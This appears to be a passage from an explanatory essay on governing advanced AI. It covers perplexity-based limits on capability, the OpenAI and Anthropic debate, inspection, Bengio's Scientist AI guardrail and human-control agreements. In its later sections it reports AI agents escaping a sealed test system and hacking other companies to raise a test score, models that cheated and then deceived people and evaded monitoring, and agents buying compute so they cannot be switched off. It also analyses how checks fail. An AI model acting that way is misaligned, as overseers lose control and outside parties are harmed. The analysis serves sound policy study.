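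Many decisions fall between automating tasks and handing over government, so the line between the two may be hard to maintain. If people let AI systems run the power grid and the hospitals for thirty years, they could still pass a law to take back control, but there might be nobody left who knew how to run them.

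## Limiting the gap or limiting the power: proposals for AI

People could try to avoid this kind of dependence in two ways. They could limit the gap by keeping AI from becoming much more intelligent than they are, or they could let its intelligence grow but limit its power by restricting what it can do.

### A limit on how far AI may get ahead

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limiting the gap. They want AI laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor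 what the models do.

Altman and Brockman want to limit intelligence in order to keep control, though their proposal sounds like the view that the gap itself does harm. Someone who thinks only coercion does harm could therefore support the proposal, as long as they also expect that an AI far enough ahead would use its intelligence to gain power nobody gave it.

The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit can change and still be a limit, as speed limits do in bad weather. But the proposed limit has no effect until someone specifies it.

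### Measuring intelligence by predicting text

The number could come from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose it gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. On average, the model predicted these tokens as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely ones, so its perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each of these three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

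Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's own results and proposed the measure as a common standard. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures, from which we can work out the rest of this table:

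| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. This is plausible because a model can't reliably predict the next line of a proof unless it can follow the proof. A measure of prediction leaves out money, authority and tools, so it separates intelligence from power better than Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition does.

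But perplexity doesn't measure the gap between models and people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. A good engineer may be poor at guessing the next word of a random web page, so nobody can use perplexity scores to determine how large a lead over humans is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, a laboratory might not discover that it had set a limit too high until it had built the model.

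Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Laboratories could fix this by measuring prediction per character, but they would also have to test their models on the same texts and keep those texts out of the training data.

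### Kaplan's answer

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

First, loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, sets the losses of four OpenAI models beside the overall capability scores that Anthropic gave them:

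| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against prediction losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. So a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of what OpenAI built before 2026.

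Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a laboratory could change its training methods to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Golfers can similarly play badly on purpose to keep a high handicap.

His third objection is that a limit could make AI harder to control, because laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 describes Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

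In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov uses downloadable models to estimate how much such a limit would slow progress. Capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the best open models. If the same is true of the leading laboratories, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. A lead over people that would have grown by 20 points in a year would still grow by about 10, and by more if laboratories moved researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

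Perplexity could still be useful despite these objections. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan suggests three: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two laboratories' positions are fairly close, and adding Kaplan's measures would answer his first objection. But a laboratory could still game the limits by making a model do badly on the other tests too. A model's ability to evade monitoring also reflects its power as much as its intelligence.

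### Who would check the laboratories?

An inspector would need access to unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's figures include three such models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A limit on released models alone would not have applied to any of the three.

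Inspectors might prefer to look for very large training runs, since data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. But 机器之心 also quotes an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. If laboratories keep finding ways to train models with less computation, inspectors who count calculations will miss more and more models. They would probably have to run tests inside the laboratories, with the authority to look at everything.

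Without inspection, each laboratory has a reason to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game the Heidelberg players faced. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Amodei and others signed a statement saying that the tools for coordinating the pace of automated research don't exist yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

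### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose letting AI become more intelligent but taking away any goals of its own or its means of acting on the world. They argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has both of these as well as intelligence. A thermostat is safe because it has almost no intelligence, even though it has a goal and can act on it. A highly intelligent system with no goals, or no way to act, would also be fairly safe. Removing any one of the three should therefore prevent most losses of control.

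"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" lists several partial ways to limit an AI. Developers can restrict its knowledge to one subject, reduce the range of actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead. The paper's main proposal, Scientist AI, is a system without goals. One part generates theories that could explain what has been observed and gives each a probability, and the other uses these theories to answer questions.

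Suppose someone asks whether a drug will help a patient. One theory of the disease, with a probability of 0.7, gives the drug a 0.9 chance of working. A rival theory, with a probability of 0.3, gives it a 0.2 chance. The drug's overall chance of working is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate 0.9, which is overconfident.

Scientist AI would also try to explain what people write, whereas present models learn to imitate it. A builder might write that a bridge is safe because it is safe or because the builder wants to be paid.

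Predictions can influence events even if the system making them has no goal of doing so. A forecast that a candidate will lose, for example, may keep that candidate's supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the AI what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. They also want to keep its training separate from its real-world effects, so that it never learns to give answers because they bring about convenient results. In their design, the training problem has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. If they are right, a wider intelligence gap between this kind of AI and people would make the AI more accurate but no more dangerous.

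Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents that do have goals. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if that probability was too high. People would have to choose the cut-off carefully. If it allowed actions with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took 10,000 such actions a day would cause serious harm about once a day on average.

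The design's weakest point is that other people can supply the goals. A programmer could write a short loop that queries the system for the action most likely to make money, carries it out, and repeats. The system and the loop together would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that the system's predictions can be turned into designs for experiments, but the same step could turn them into plans for a fraud. They propose using a second copy of the system to withhold harmful answers, but someone who controlled the program could remove that copy.

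Companies also have commercial reasons to build agents, as the popularity of OpenClaw suggests. A laboratory that sold only predictions might lose customers to one whose AI could also book flights. The proposal would therefore probably need legal enforcement, at least for the most capable systems.

Checking compliance should be easier in one respect, because an inspector can see whether an AI has access to a bank account or an email server without measuring its intelligence. Confirming that a system has no goals is much harder. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that their training method would produce such a system, but their proposal is a research plan rather than a test an inspector could use.

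### Human control on paper

Governments have mostly talked about power, especially weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, reported by Catherine Thorbecke in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

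Also in November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

These statements fit the coercion-only view well, since an army is the clearest means of coercion. But "involved" is a weak word. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on an AI-generated list is involved, but may have no idea whether the list is right. The rule would be more useful if it required that the officer have enough time and information to refuse. Compliance would still be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human order may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the wait overnight. Governments would have to either let their rivals examine their weapons software or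 trust each other to comply.

### Can limits on power hold if the gap keeps growing?

Some limits on power don't require anyone to be clever. An AI on a computer connected to nothing else can't send money abroad, and as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people decide what to connect. But limits can fail even when nobody chooses to relax them. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a sealed test system onto the internet, where they broke into the systems of at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test.

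The escape is good evidence of conversion, because the agents used their skill to gain access that nobody had given them. It doesn't show that they had outgrown human supervision, since a skilled human hacker might have managed the same thing. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball has described a further step, in which AI agents earn money and buy their own computing power. Such agents would no longer depend on an owner who could switch them off.

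Adding more checks helps less as the gap widens. Suppose three independent checks each catch nine out of ten attempts to break the rules, so that only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If a more intelligent AI can fool each check half the time, 1 attempt in 8 gets through, and it would take ten checks to get back to about 1 in 1,000. The checks also may not be independent, since a trick that fools one may fool them all.

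Pachocki expects current checks on models to keep getting less reliable, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. Many of today's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and he suggests a successor to them as the milestone for passing the first limit. His proposal could slow the growth of the gap while people worked on control. A guardrail like Scientist AI would narrow the gap between the checker and the system it checks, which might let limits on power last longer. People would then have to trust the guardrail, so they would need to test it while they could still understand its mistakes.

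Limits on power probably can't hold indefinitely against an AI with its own goals that keeps getting further ahead. They are more likely to hold if the intelligence gap grows slowly enough for the limits to improve with it.

### Are limits on the gap needed if power is well controlled?

If people could be sure of keeping control of AI, the case for limiting its intelligence would be much weaker, because a limit delays new medicines and cheaper goods. Assured control would also answer Sparrow's worry about domination, since an AI that people could always stop would not be their master.

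But control over AI leaves some people with power over others. A company with a perfectly obedient AI, far more intelligent than anything its competitors or its government had, could use it to win elections or build weapons. Agreed limits on the intelligence gap would restrain the company as well as the AI. Scientist AI might not restrain the company, because it would answer the company's questions as accurately as anyone else's.

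Good control of power also wouldn't prevent the smaller losses that happen without threats. A bank could ask an AI that has no goals and cannot act which charges its customers are least likely to notice, and then add those charges. A limit on the most capable models wouldn't help those customers much either. The Haiku users in Anthropic's market lost out to Opus, and the laboratories already had more capable models than Opus when they began to discuss limits. Imposing duties on the bank or giving customers a better agent would help them more.
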